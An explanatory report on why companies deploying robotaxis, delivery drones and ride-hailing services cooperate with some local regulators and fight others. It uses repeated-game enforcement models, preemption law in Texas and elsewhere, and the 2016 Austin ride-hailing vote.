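# Why companies that deploy AI and platform services cooperate with some local regulators and fight others

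## The companies, the local authorities and four kinds of relation

Robotaxis, delivery drones and ride-hailing apps are commercial services that run in public space, on city streets, at the kerb and in the air above houses. A deployer is a company that puts such a service into use in a place, whether or not it built the technology. The local regulator is the body that governs how the service runs there. It may be a city, a county, a school district, a fire or transport agency, or a state office. Deployers and regulators deal with each other over permits, blocked streets, accident reports and fees, and the same deployer often gets on well with one regulator and badly with another.

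### What each service asks of a place

A robotaxi is a for-hire car that carries passengers with no human driver. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transport department of Washington, D.C., lists Phoenix, San Francisco, Austin, Las Vegas, Atlanta and Los Angeles among the cities where automated vehicles already operate. Robotaxis need road space, kerb space for pickups, and depots with enough electricity to charge a fleet. They also take up the time of first responders (police, fire and ambulance crews), who have to know how to move a stopped car with nobody in it. The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), a body of North American city transport agencies, says in its guide for city staff, *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), that if the car has no steering wheel, the best option in an emergency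 may be to push it aside with a large vehicle.

Delivery drones need launch sites on the ground and low airspace, generally below 400 feet. Drone delivery is growing quickly. Ryan (2026) reported in *States Sue FAA Over Drone Delivery Review* that Amazon planned to reach nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026, and that Wing, another drone company, had asked for federal approval of a network with up to 75 sites around Houston.

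Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Lyft match passengers with drivers who use their own cars. They require little that is physically new, since the cars are ordinary, but they have wanted to avoid taxi rules. In 2014 a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona took Uber's Spanish company to court because neither it nor its drivers held the licences that the city's taxi regulation required. The outcome depended on whether Uber was an online intermediary, which EU rules on electronic commerce would protect from the claim, or a transport business, which they would not. In *Asociación Profesional Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Uber was a transport business because drivers and passengers could not do without the app and Uber had decisive influence over the conditions under which the drivers worked.

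### Who governs what

In the United States, responsibility for regulating cars is traditionally divided among three levels of government. According to Buckley and colleagues, the federal government handles vehicle safety standards; the states handle registration, driver licensing, insurance and traffic law; and municipalities handle kerbs, street infrastructure and operating permits. This division depends on the vehicle and the driver being separate. In a robotaxi the software is the driver, so the federal question of whether the car is safe merges with the state question of whether the driver is fit, and it is no longer obvious which level of government should decide.

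Congress has not passed a federal framework for autonomous vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would create one, was left out of the transport package that a House committee passed in the spring, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026). States have filled much of the gap, many of them through preemption, in which a higher government's law removes or limits a lower government's power to regulate. US cities therefore fall into three legal situations: some states bar local rules completely (Texas, Florida), some control the permits themselves (California), and some are still working out a framework. In other states, bills have failed. Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans are trying to write local ordinances for robotaxis already being tested on their streets, as Axios reported in *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*.

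The division of authority over drones is clearer and gives cities less power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alone regulates flight safety and the efficient use of airspace, at every altitude down to the ground. The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet* (2023) leaves states and localities their powers over zoning, privacy, trespass and the location of take-off and landing sites. A citywide ban on flights would very likely fail in court. Newton, Massachusetts, forbade low flights over private land without the owner's permission and over public land without the city's. In 2017 a federal court found that the two rules together amounted to a ban, which frustrated the aims of Congress and the FAA.

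Federal drone rules are unfinished. Many operators still rely on individual waivers to fly beyond the pilot's sight. The general rule to replace those waivers was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

Cities' most secure power over both cars and drones is their control of land. They can usually decide whether a robotaxi company may build a charging depot, but not always whether its cars may drive on city streets. NACTO advises cities to use depot approval to bargain for data.

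Europe differs mainly in how much say the local level keeps. In the EU, the Uber judgment left each member state to set the conditions for ride-hailing within the general rules of the treaties. Britain, outside the EU, has built a national permit for driverless passenger services with a local veto inside it. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), describes how this works in England for a service that resembles a taxi:

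- The company applies to a national agency, which asks every taxi licensing authority in the proposed area for consent.
- Each authority has six weeks to answer yes or no. It does not have to judge whether the car can drive safely, because national agencies do that.
- A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the law provides no specific right of appeal.
- If the authority does not answer, or refuses without giving reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

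The London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026) explains that Transport for London still licenses taxis and private-hire cars but can only give or withhold consent for driverless services. Austin has no such veto because Texas law forbids its cities to regulate robotaxis.

### Four kinds of relation

A relation is cooperative when both sides share information, answer requests and settle disputes by negotiation. It is adversarial when they evade, withhold information, sue, fine or try to remove each other's power. This report distinguishes four kinds of relation because these two leave out many cases, especially cities that neither fight nor cooperate because nobody has consulted them.

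| Relation | What it consists of | Signs an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Working cooperation | Both sides exchange information and negotiate over problems | Named contacts, answered requests, regular data, agreed emergency procedures, changes to the service after complaints |
| Imposed coexistence | The service runs on a higher government's authority; the city cannot refuse it and gets little from the company | No local permit, unanswered data requests, city staff piecing together what the fleet is doing |
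| Open conflict | One or both sides evade, withhold, punish or try to strip the other of power | Cease-and-desist letters, lawsuits, fines, lobbying for preemption or for a ban |
| Exclusion | The service does not run, because a law or a regulator keeps it out | Refused permits, statutory bans, conditions that the deployer cannot meet |

Imposed coexistence is the easiest relation to overlook because it produces few headlines. NACTO suggests that cities in this position work around companies that don't answer their questions by logging calls to the city's complaint line, counting robotaxis in existing video footage to estimate fleet size, and adding a robotaxi checkbox to police crash forms.

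A city that lacks legal power does not always belong in this second row, because some companies answer requests that nobody can compel them to answer. For example, companies have run training sessions for first responders in many places. NACTO is more pessimistic about data, and expects companies to withhold trip and mileage figures unless a permit requires disclosure. The same company can therefore have working cooperation with a city's fire department and imposed coexistence with its transport department. It is often better to classify the relation agency by agency than to apply one category to the whole city.

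A lawsuit can show friction around a deployer without being direct evidence of how the deployer and the local regulator treat each other, so it matters who is suing whom. On 28 September 2026, fifteen states and Harris County, Texas, sued the FAA over the expansion of drone delivery because they consider its environmental review inadequate. They sued the FAA rather than Amazon or Wing because local government has little power over the flights themselves, and the FAA approves them. In Barcelona, the plaintiffs were taxi drivers rather than the city.

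A company can also be excluded while on civil terms with the local authorities. Several companies are testing in Washington, D.C., and intend to carry passengers once the law allows it. Exclusion can also be selective. A New Jersey bill would require automated vehicles to carry cameras plus at least two other sensors. This would in effect ban Tesla's camera-only service, as Axios points out, but competitors with the required sensors could continue operating.

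### Leniency and capture

Leniency, meaning few rules or little enforcement, can be mistaken for cooperation. Suppose a small town has no ordinance on delivery drones. Nobody complains much, and when the town clerk writes to ask how many flights there are each day, the company doesn't reply. The company and the town have no conflict, but they aren't cooperating either. A company can also cooperate with a strict city, which might fine it for blocking a bus lane and receive the vehicle's log the next morning without a fight.

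Regulatory capture, where the regulator serves the company's interest instead of the public's, is harder to recognize. A county transport office might, for example, let a robotaxi company draft the county's incident form. The draft has no question about delayed ambulances, and the office doesn't add one because it likes being the company's showcase. Emails get answered within the hour, and the relation shows every sign of a model one in the table's first row. To detect capture, an observer must also check whether the regulator still decides against the company when the evidence calls for it, using evidence the company did not supply.

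### Why permission to operate is a poor measure

The number of places where each company has permission to operate is easy to count, but it mostly measures something other than these relations.

Permission often comes from a government other than the local one. The Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped* (2025) notes that Texas now requires state permits for fully autonomous vehicles. A permit to operate in Austin therefore reflects the state's view of the company, not the city's. In England, counting permissions could mislead for another reason, because an authority that never opened the letter would be recorded as agreeing.

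A missing permission is no easier to interpret. London's first robotaxi service, Wayve's cars on the Uber app, runs under ordinary private-hire licences with a human in the driver's seat. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) found that the new driverless permit route was still unused in September. Someone counting driverless permits would have scored London at zero and might have inferred hostility, even though Transport for London had no application to decide on. Granting a permit is also a single event, while relations change from month to month under the same permit. Answered requests and shared data take more work to collect, but they track the relation itself.

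### The selection problem

Even with better measures, it is hard to tell why relations turn out well. Companies tend to go first where they expect a welcome, so good relations may be due to the company's conduct or to a place that was already receptive.

There is decent evidence that they choose this way. Waymo, now the best-known robotaxi company, spent weeks in 2016 considering and visiting possible sites for its first commercial service before choosing Phoenix. Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities*, based on interviews with the company, lists a friendly regulatory environment among the attractions. Phoenix also had new roads, a growing population and no snow.

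Buckley and colleagues heard much the same from five operators in 2024, among them Uber, Volkswagen and the delivery-vehicle company Nuro. The operators wanted strong demand, good infrastructure and predictability, above all in regulation. They were less interested in regions with elaborate reporting rules. Entering a market costs so much, for a depot, staff, mapping and training for fire crews, that they would not risk the money where later rules might wipe it out. They may have overstated this, since they were talking to consultants for a city that was about to write its own rules and had good reason to suggest that light rules attract business. But the claim fits what Waymo did, and it would be odd for a company short of cash to behave otherwise.

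An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a company operates in 40 cities, 20 of them friendly to new technology and 20 wary. Relations turn out well in 75% of the friendly cities and 25% of the wary ones, whatever the company does. The company trains fire crews before launch in 16 friendly cities and 4 wary ones, because friendly cities are more likely to respond when it contacts them. Relations go well in 12 + 1 = 13 of the 20 cities with training and 3 + 4 = 7 of the 20 without. Training therefore appears to raise the success rate from 35% to 65%, even though the example assumes it has no effect.

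The example assumes that we can observe all 40 cities, which is a little optimistic. In practice, the company may never enter the most hostile ones, so they would be missing from the record.

The most informative places are therefore the ones that companies enter for reasons other than welcoming local authorities. Washington is a good candidate. The operators Buckley and colleagues interviewed found it an awkward place to run a business, with few suitable depot sites, but wanted to be there so that members of Congress could ride in the cars. Dense, rich cities are also good candidates, because the potential revenue can outweigh a difficult regulator.

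### Two comparisons that help

Suppose we could score how well company *c* gets on with place *p*, and that the score were a sum of three parts:

score(*c*, *p*) = company(*c*) + place(*p*) + match(*c*, *p*)

A company's relation with a local authority depends partly on what the company brings everywhere, such as its technology, its lawyers and its habits of answering or ignoring letters. It also depends on local laws, politics and streets, which affect every company there. Finally, it depends on things particular to that company and that authority, such as a bad accident and how the two sides handled it.

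The first comparison follows one company through several places. Subtracting Waymo's score in San Francisco from its score in Phoenix cancels the company part, leaving differences between the places and between the company's match with each. If the same firm with the same cars gets on well in one and badly in the other, its general character can't explain the difference. Companies learn, though, and a company is more practised in its tenth city than in its first, so it is best to compare places in the same year or at the same stage of launch. The company also chose the places and their order, so the comparison reduces selection bias but does not remove it.

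The second comparison is between several companies in one place. Every robotaxi company in San Francisco faces the same state permits, the same hills and the same fire department. If one is in constant trouble and another is not, the difference lies in what the companies did or in how the city treated them. This design largely removes the choice of city as an explanation, at least among companies that all chose to come. But companies arrive at different times, and a city may treat a later one more harshly because of what an earlier one did. Fleets also differ greatly in size, so raw counts of complaints or crashes are misleading. Most of the automated-vehicle crash reports in the federal database come from Waymo, but Buckley and colleagues warn that nobody has adjusted those figures for miles driven or vehicles in service, and that a company with more reports may just have more cars on the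 road. Cities that want to make this adjustment need mileage data, which is among the things companies are least likely to volunteer.

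## When cooperation pays: a model of repeated dealings

A company that withholds its mileage data from a city may be acting sensibly if it expects the city to use the data to issue fines. Sharing the data would do it little harm if the city only used them to plan pickup zones. The city also has to guess what the company will do, because an official who waives a rule in return for a promise will look foolish if the promise is broken. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, treated this problem as a game between a firm and an enforcement agency. The model is decades older than ride-hailing, and its examples come from pollution and factory safety, but it gives exact conditions under which two self-interested parties will cooperate.

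### The enforcement game

In each period the company either complies or evades, and the regulator is either flexible or strict. A flexible regulator overlooks trivial violations and accepts a cheaper method if it works. A strict one enforces every rule to the letter. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The company's payoff is one of four values, conventionally labeled T (temptation), R (reward), P (punishment) and S (sucker). The numbers here are invented, and higher is better.

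| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | R = 3: mutual cooperation | S = 0: the company does its part and pays heavily anyway |
| Company evades | T = 5: the company gets away with it | P = 1: mutual conflict |

Scholz's figures start from two air-pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm changed its production process and cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have. Scholz estimated that this cost the firm perhaps $2 million a year and removed 100 tons. In another district, a firm fought the agency for years, then installed the smallest legal device and ran it badly. This probably cost it more than $3 million a year and removed 75 tons at best. The other two outcomes are hypothetical. A firm that fools a flexible agency spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. A firm that cleans up voluntarily but must then also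 install the official equipment spends $4 million and removes 125 tons.

If the two sides meet only once, the company does better by evading, whether the regulator is flexible (5 instead of 3) or strict (1 instead of 0). The regulator likewise does better by being strict, which removes another 25 tons whether or not the company complies. So both choose conflict, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that tests a few cars in a town for one summer and never intends to return is roughly in this position.

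### How much the future has to count

In repeated dealings, a company that evades now can lose future cooperation. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. The factor is low if the company needs money urgently or doubts that the relationship will last.

Suppose the regulator starts out flexible, but becomes strict forever once the company has evaded. A company that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − *d*) in total. A company that evades gets T once and P in every later period. Complying is at least as good when

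R/(1 − *d*) ≥ T + *d*P/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives R ≥ T − *d*(T − P), and therefore

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. This isn't very demanding, since Scholz put the discount factor of an average industrial corporation at 0.8, based on a cost of capital of about 20% a year. But a company close to bankruptcy could easily fall below 0.5. Scholz cites earlier work with Syng Rhee in which firms that had fallen behind their peers were the most likely to break the law.

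So far the regulator has noticed evasion after one period. If it takes *k* periods, the company collects T in each of them before the punishment starts. Complying is then best when R ≥ T(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *d*ᵏP, which gives

*d*ᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For *k* = 3, the threshold rises to the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. If a period is a year, Scholz's average corporation would still narrowly comply. If detection took four years, the threshold would be 0.84 and the corporation would evade, which gives cities a good reason to want prompt incident reports.

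Weak punishment also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the company's payoff from conflict is P = 2.5, the threshold is 2/2.5 = 0.8. At P = 3, conflict is no worse for the company than cooperation, so the threshold reaches 1 and the threat deters no company, however patient. A city whose state has taken away its power to regulate may be in this situation. Slow detection and weak punishment also compound each other. With P = 2.5 and detection after three periods, the threshold is about 0.93.

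Regulators can also change R. If a city demands so much from a cooperative company that R falls from 3 to 2, the original threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Scholz worked an example of the opposite effect, in which flexible rules saved firms 10% of their compliance costs and the threshold fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Raising R may be useful to weak cities. If a city with P = 2.5 offers faster approval of charging depots, worth 1 per period, to every company it believes is cooperating, R rises to 4. T also rises, to 6, because undetected evaders get the same benefit. The threshold still falls, from 0.8 to 2/3.5, or about 0.57.

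### Forgiveness and escalating penalties

Permanent punishment would be a bad policy, although it keeps the algebra simple. Scholz points out that a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to reform. Regulators also make mistakes. If a city never forgives, and each year there is a 5% chance that it treats a firm's honest error as evasion, fewer than half of its cooperative relationships will survive 14 years.

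Scholz therefore recommends tit-for-tat, under which the regulator starts out flexible and then cooperates or not depending on what the company did in the previous period. A company that returns to compliance gets flexible treatment again one period later. Tit-for-tat did very well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which strategies submitted by game theorists played each other in matches of about 200 rounds.

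Forgiveness, however, lets a company evade, comply for one period under a strict regulator, and evade again, collecting T, S, T, S and so on. Steady compliance is better than this only if *d* is also at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 with the numbers in the table. Cooperation therefore requires a more patient company when the regulator forgives this quickly than when it never forgives.

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) turned the idea into a design for agencies. The regulator has a pyramid of penalties, with the mildest and most common at the bottom. The regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the licence and finally revokes it. It moves back down when the company improves. For a robotaxi fleet, the steps might be a phone call about a blocked bus lane, a written warning, a fine, a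 cap on the number of cars and a suspension.

The intermediate steps matter because an agency with a single drastic penalty can rarely use it. A regulator that can only take a television station off the air will almost never do so, and the station knows this. Transport for London, which can only give or withhold consent for driverless services, may face the same difficulty. In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, Scholz (1997) argues that smaller penalties also limit the damage when one side misreads the other, but that the largest credible penalty determines how much an agency can get from every company it deals with, including the cooperative ones. A city that can make phone calls and write letters but can't fine or suspend a company has only the lowest steps of the enforcement pyramid.

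Ayres and Braithwaite also favour starting with persuasion because companies don't all want the same thing. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including coal mining and nursing homes, and concluded that most managers care about both making money and behaving responsibly. A regulator that starts by punishing them weakens their sense of responsibility, while one that only ever persuades invites managers who are thinking about money to exploit it. A few owners may respond to neither. Some inspectors told Braithwaite about nursing-home proprietors who let the government close them down rather than obey. Fines don't work on such people, which is why the pyramid ends with the loss of the licence.

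### A third party to guard against capture

The conditions that favour cooperation also favour capture. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on a 1986 study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite, which found that agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. The model predicts this because all of these conditions make another meeting more likely, but a theory of capture predicts it equally well. Rotating staff is the usual protection against corruption, but it breaks up the long relationships that cooperation depends on.

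Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a change in what the regulator wants. A captured regulator gives weight *a* to the company's payoff and 1 − *a* to the public's. Suppose the public's payoffs mirror the company's in the table. If the regulator leaves an evading company alone, the company gets 5 and the public gets 0, so the regulator values the outcome at 5*a*. If the regulator is strict, both get 1, so it values the outcome at 1. Once *a* exceeds 0.2, the regulator prefers to leave the evasion alone, so even fairly modest sympathy for the company removes the threat that kept it honest.

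Some sympathy for the company is useful, however, because a regulator with none is tempted to be strict even when the company complies. With the same numbers, that temptation disappears only when *a* exceeds 0.4, well above the level at which the regulator stops punishing evasion. As part of their answer, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that agencies should train their staff to regard both harassing a cooperative company and indulging one that cheats as professional failures.

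They would also bring in a third party, such as an environmental group or a trade union, with three rights:

- It sees all the information that the regulator sees.
- It has a seat at the table when the company and the regulator negotiate.
- It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

A company that wants to evade the rules safely must now win over the third party as well as the agency. If four groups have these rights, it must win over all four and the agency, because any group it fails to persuade can still go to court. A group could also sell out, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rivals to be able to compete for its place.

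The opposite danger is that a zealous group will attack a company even when it complies, because confrontation pleases the group's members. Barcelona's taxi drivers, for example, would have been a well-informed but impatient third party in dealings with Uber. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to become more reasonable once they have real influence and can win things that matter to their members. That is plausible for a firefighters' union that wants robotaxis to stay out of the way of fire engines, but less so for people whose living depends on the service failing.

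*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues more broadly that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, so their remedies are unlikely to serve the general welfare. Keeping up the results is also a practical problem. Fine (2017) studied a later version of the idea, in which agencies enforce US labour standards together with outside organisations, and found that the partnerships needed more formal arrangements and ongoing funding to sustain their results.

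### Tests in workplace safety

The best-known test of the model comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (Scholz, 1991) compared the enforcement of OSHA rules across states, 34 of them according to Ayres and Braithwaite. Enforcement did more to reduce injuries where it was more cooperative, meaning that it concentrated firm action on the worst offenders.

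The model predicts this result, but states did not adopt their styles of enforcement at random. A state with well-run factories might find it easier to be flexible, and the same selection problem arises with robotaxi companies and friendly cities. The test also measured the general style of enforcement, not whether individual firms weighed future losses against present gains.

Scholz also found that the policy's intended beneficiaries opposed and sabotaged cooperation. Labour involvement was associated with less effective enforcement, which seems to count against the third-party remedy. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that involvement was measured by complaints per worker, and that poor enforcement may cause complaints. They add that a right to complain is far weaker than a place in the negotiations. Both points are fair, but there is still little evidence for the remedy.

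*Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, which Scholz co-wrote, is more informative about penalties. It followed individual plants over time and corrected for the fact that injuries can cause inspections. Injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but inspections without a penalty had no apparent effect. OSHA enforcement as a whole reduced injuries in the sample by only about 2%.

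These results only partly fit the model. Some punishment seems to be necessary, as the model predicts. But by 1997 Scholz was reporting that the size of the penalty made little difference, whereas in the model deterrence depends on the size of the loss. His explanation is that a penalty draws managers' attention to hazards they would have wanted to fix anyway, because accidents are expensive. If so, many of these managers were not weighing whether to evade the rules. A small fine for blocking an ambulance might work in the same way, by alerting an engineer who can fix the problem. OSHA's fines were tiny, however, so we can infer little from this finding about the effect of threatening to suspend a whole fleet.

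### Elections, other cities and other agencies

In the model, one company and one regulator remember each other indefinitely, but real local officials leave office. If a new mayor disregards how companies behaved in the past, the company should multiply *d* by the chance that the current administration survives. With *d* = 0.8 and a one-in-four chance of a fresh start each year, the effective value is 0.6, which is still above 0.5. With a two-in-five chance it is 0.48, which is too low to sustain cooperation. Written agreements and permanent staff help because they preserve the record after an election. Scholz notes that an expected change can weaken cooperation before it happens. A company that expects the state to abolish the city's powers in January has little reason to build up goodwill in the autumn.

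A robotaxi company also deals with many cities at once. If they all punish a company that cheats any one of them, cooperation becomes easier to enforce when the cities differ, but not when they are identical. With identical cities, the company would do best to cheat them all at the same time, and its gains would grow as fast as its losses. But if a strong city has P = 1 and a weak one has P = 3, adding up their payoffs gives a threshold for the pair of (10 − 6)/(10 − 4), or about 0.67, although the weak city could never secure cooperation alone. The strong city would have to punish a company that had cheated only its neighbour, and few mayors will do that.

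Precedent discourages cooperation. Suppose giving a city the data it asks for would lower the company's payoff by 0.1 per period, while a quarrel with that city would lower it by R − P = 2. The company should agree. But if 39 other cities would then ask for the same data, agreeing would lower its payoff by 4, and refusal makes sense even though it looks unreasonable to the city that asked. Scholz discusses the related case of a player who tries to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The other side tends to respond in kind. He thinks this is most likely in the first court cases over new regulations, and most robotaxi rules are new.

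A city has several agencies, and Scholz warns that a single punitive prosecutor can remove a company's incentive to cooperate with anyone. Suppose that in half of all periods some other agency is strict with the company regardless of what it has done. Complying is then worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 on average and evading (5 + 1)/2 = 3, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to (3 − 1.5)/(3 − 1) = 0.75. A fire department that wants frank accounts of what went wrong at an emergency therefore has reason to care how the city attorney uses them.

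Companies are divided too, and a regulator can sometimes use this. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors take inspectors aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask them to insist on a repair. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that inspectors get more of these tips as friendly persuaders than as tough enforcers. A fire captain on good terms with a robotaxi company's local manager might hear about a fault in the same way, and the transport department could then demand that the company fix it.

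## Preemption: when a higher government removes local power

A city can't threaten a company with penalties that state law forbids it to impose. In the model of repeated dealings, this means the company loses little by fighting, and cooperation is harder to sustain. Preemption could also have the opposite effect, because a city that can't block a service has little to fight about, so the two sides turn to practical matters such as towing and training. A rival claim is that the fight continues in the state capital, the courts and the press.

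### Express and implied preemption

Preemption is express when a statute explicitly bars lower governments from regulating something. It is implied when the statute contains no such ban but a court concludes that it displaces local rules anyway. American courts find implied preemption on two main grounds. Field preemption applies when the higher government regulates a subject so completely that lower governments may not add their own rules. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both sets of rules, or when the local rule obstructs the purpose of the higher law.

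In 2017, Texas passed two laws that expressly ban local regulation. One of them, *H.B. No. 100*, made regulating ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state". Cities may not tax the companies, require local permits, set fares or impose other requirements. Airports and cruise terminals can still make rules and charge reasonable fees, and cities can apply ordinary traffic rules as long as they treat ride-hailing cars like any others.

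Under *§ 545.452* of the Texas Transportation Code (2026), a political subdivision, such as a city or county, "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" that is "related to the operation of an automated motor vehicle or automated driving system". This broad ban stops Austin from making companies share data or keep their cars out of certain areas, according to *Mobility Committee laments state law curtailing city's power over driverless car companies* (Swiatecki, 2023). A zoning rule about where a company may charge its fleet is probably safer, because it concerns land more than driving, but a company could dispute that.

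The Texas Transportation Code's *Section 545.452. Subchapter and Department Govern Exclusively* (2019) shows that the original clause also bound state agencies. So for eight years, Texas kept this power from its cities without giving it to a state agency. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, in force since September 2025, filled the gap at state level but gave cities no new powers. A company that runs a commercial service without drivers now needs authorization from the state's motor vehicle department, which must grant it if the application meets the requirements. The company must also file a plan that tells emergency crews how to reach a specialist and how to move or tow the car. If a vehicle endangers the public, the department can restrict or suspend it, normally after giving the company time to fix the problem.

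Drone law relies more on implied preemption. When a drone owner in Newton, Massachusetts, challenged his city's ordinance, no federal statute expressly barred cities from regulating drones. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), the judge did not accept that the federal government had taken over the whole field, because the FAA itself expected states and cities to make some drone rules. But Newton lost on conflict preemption, because its rules requiring permission from landowners or the city together amounted to a ban. The rule for private land covered flights below 400 feet, and federal rules generally keep small drones below that height, so a pilot who obeyed both had almost nowhere to fly.

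That reasoning is narrower than the FAA's claim to sole authority over flight safety and airspace. Implied preemption therefore leaves both sides more to litigate, because a city that wants to limit delivery drones can't be sure which of its rules a court would strike down. Austin, by contrast, can be fairly sure that a robotaxi ordinance would fail.

### Peace or displacement

The argument that preemption leads to peace between cities and companies rests on incentives. City officials who have no veto gain little by opposing a service, so they may as well help it run smoothly. The company has no local permit to lose, so it can speak frankly without worrying that the city will use its admissions to justify a stricter rule.

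Both points assume that the two sides fight only about permission. But city officials also object to blocked fire engines and missing data, and preemption solves neither problem. It only takes away the officials' power to deal with them, so officials may turn to someone else who can act. If they do, cities that lose their powers should keep passing hostile resolutions and filing petitions, but direct them elsewhere. If preemption ends the conflict instead, there should be fewer of both.

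Who that is varies by state. NACTO sorts cities into three legal situations. The last column of the table is an inference from each arrangement.

| Situation | NACTO's examples | Who decides | Where a city can take a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully preempted | Texas, Florida | The state forbids local rules on any part of testing or operation | The company; in Texas, since 2025, also the state motor vehicle department |
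| State-led regulation | California | State agencies run the permit process in place of cities | Those agencies and the legislature |
| Framework in progress | Washington, Illinois | The state is interested but concerned, and will probably give local governments some authority | The legislators and officials who are writing the framework |

States have also differed widely in how hard it is to get a permit. By August 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had spent nine years getting 10 permits in California. It got one in Arizona in a month, and Texas could issue one within days, according to Bloomberg News' *Cruise, Waymo Cope With Robotaxi Backlash in San Francisco*.

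California's cities have nevertheless fought robotaxis more openly than Austin has. Texas law may not explain the difference. San Francisco had about 650 robotaxis at the time, while Austin had about 125 automated vehicles a few months later. More cars block more streets, and California also has unions that campaign against the service.

### Austin's ride-hailing vote

Austin still had the power to regulate ride-hailing when its fight with Uber and Lyft began. In December 2015 the city council required ride-hailing drivers to pass the fingerprint checks that taxi drivers already faced. The companies had argued against tighter rules at council meetings. After they lost, their supporters gathered more than 25,000 certified signatures for a replacement ordinance without fingerprinting. The council then had to adopt the ordinance or put it to voters.

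The council put the companies' ordinance to a public vote. On 7 May 2016, 48,673 people (56%) voted against it and 38,539 voted for it. The Texas Tribune (2016) put the two companies' spending at more than $8 million, or over $200 for each vote they won. King (2017), in *The Texas Hammer*, put it at more than $10 million. Both companies stopped service in Austin two days after the vote, although the mayor, Steve Adler, invited them to stay and negotiate.

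The companies may have spent this much to avoid a precedent, because other cities might have copied Austin's rule. The cost of fingerprinting in one city is a weaker explanation. An official of the companies' own campaign said that $8 million would easily have paid for the checks. He objected that they were discriminatory and that too few drivers would sign up. Uber was also already operating under a fingerprint rule in Houston, a city Lyft had left over the same issue. That April, Uber threatened to leave Houston too unless the city repealed its rules, which is consistent with a concern about precedent.

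Austin did not give in when Uber and Lyft left. Smaller companies that accepted fingerprinting moved in, including the nonprofit RideAustin. Uber and Lyft got what they wanted from the state through H.B. 100, which replaced the local rules with a state permit, a $5,000 annual fee and background checks without fingerprints. They returned to the city on Memorial Day 2017. The Texas Tribune reported that RideAustin provided 59,000 rides in the week before their return and 22,000 in the week that began on 4 June.

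The fight probably helped to cause the state law. Governor Greg Abbott singled out Austin when he signed the bill. In *R Street applauds Texas House passage of H.B. 100* (2017), the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported the bill, gave Austin as an example of the "disastrous results" of local policy. But 41 other states already had similar comprehensive ride-hailing laws. Regardless of Austin's vote, Uber and Lyft also wanted statewide rules so that drivers could cross city boundaries without breaking a different set of rules. Texas might well have passed something similar a few years later anyway, so the fight may have affected when the law came more than whether it came.

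Conflict can therefore cause preemption as well as result from it, which makes simple comparisons between states misleading. Suppose a researcher finds that cities with no power over ride-hailing have few open disputes with Uber. Preemption might have prevented disputes, or the worst disputes might have come first and prompted the state to step in, settling them in the companies' favor before the researcher studied the cities.

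The possibility of preemption can also influence cities that still have their powers. Suppose a mild ordinance is worth 4 to a city and a strict one is worth 6, and the state will override the strict one with probability *q*, leaving the city with nothing. If the mild ordinance is safe, the strict one is the better choice only when

6(1 − *q*) > 4

so *q* has to be below 1/3. A cautious city would pass the mild version, and an observer might mistake its caution for good relations. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, predicted in 2016 that the Austin fight could have this kind of chilling effect on other cities.

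Now suppose the state is also 50% likely to override the mild ordinance. The mild ordinance is then worth only 2 on average, and the strict one is better whenever *q* is below 2/3. The threat of preemption restrains a city only if a milder ordinance is less likely to be overridden. With so many states already passing ride-hailing laws, Austin may have had little to gain by giving way.

### Asking robotaxi companies for help

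Texas barred local robotaxi rules in 2017, years before Austin had a driverless taxi service, so the ban can't have been a response to local trouble with robotaxis. WIRED's *As Robotaxis Hit City Streets, Local Officials Often Have Little Power* (2024) attributes such laws to pressure from industry advocates.

In autumn 2023, Waymo, Cruise and Volkswagen were operating about 125 automated vehicles in Austin. The city had received 19 complaints from residents and first responders since July, most of them about Cruise, according to Axios' *Complaints mount as robotaxis roll through Austin streets*. A Cruise prototype had rolled into a small electrical building, and emergency crews had to wait for a tow truck because the vehicle had no steering wheel and they could not drive it away.

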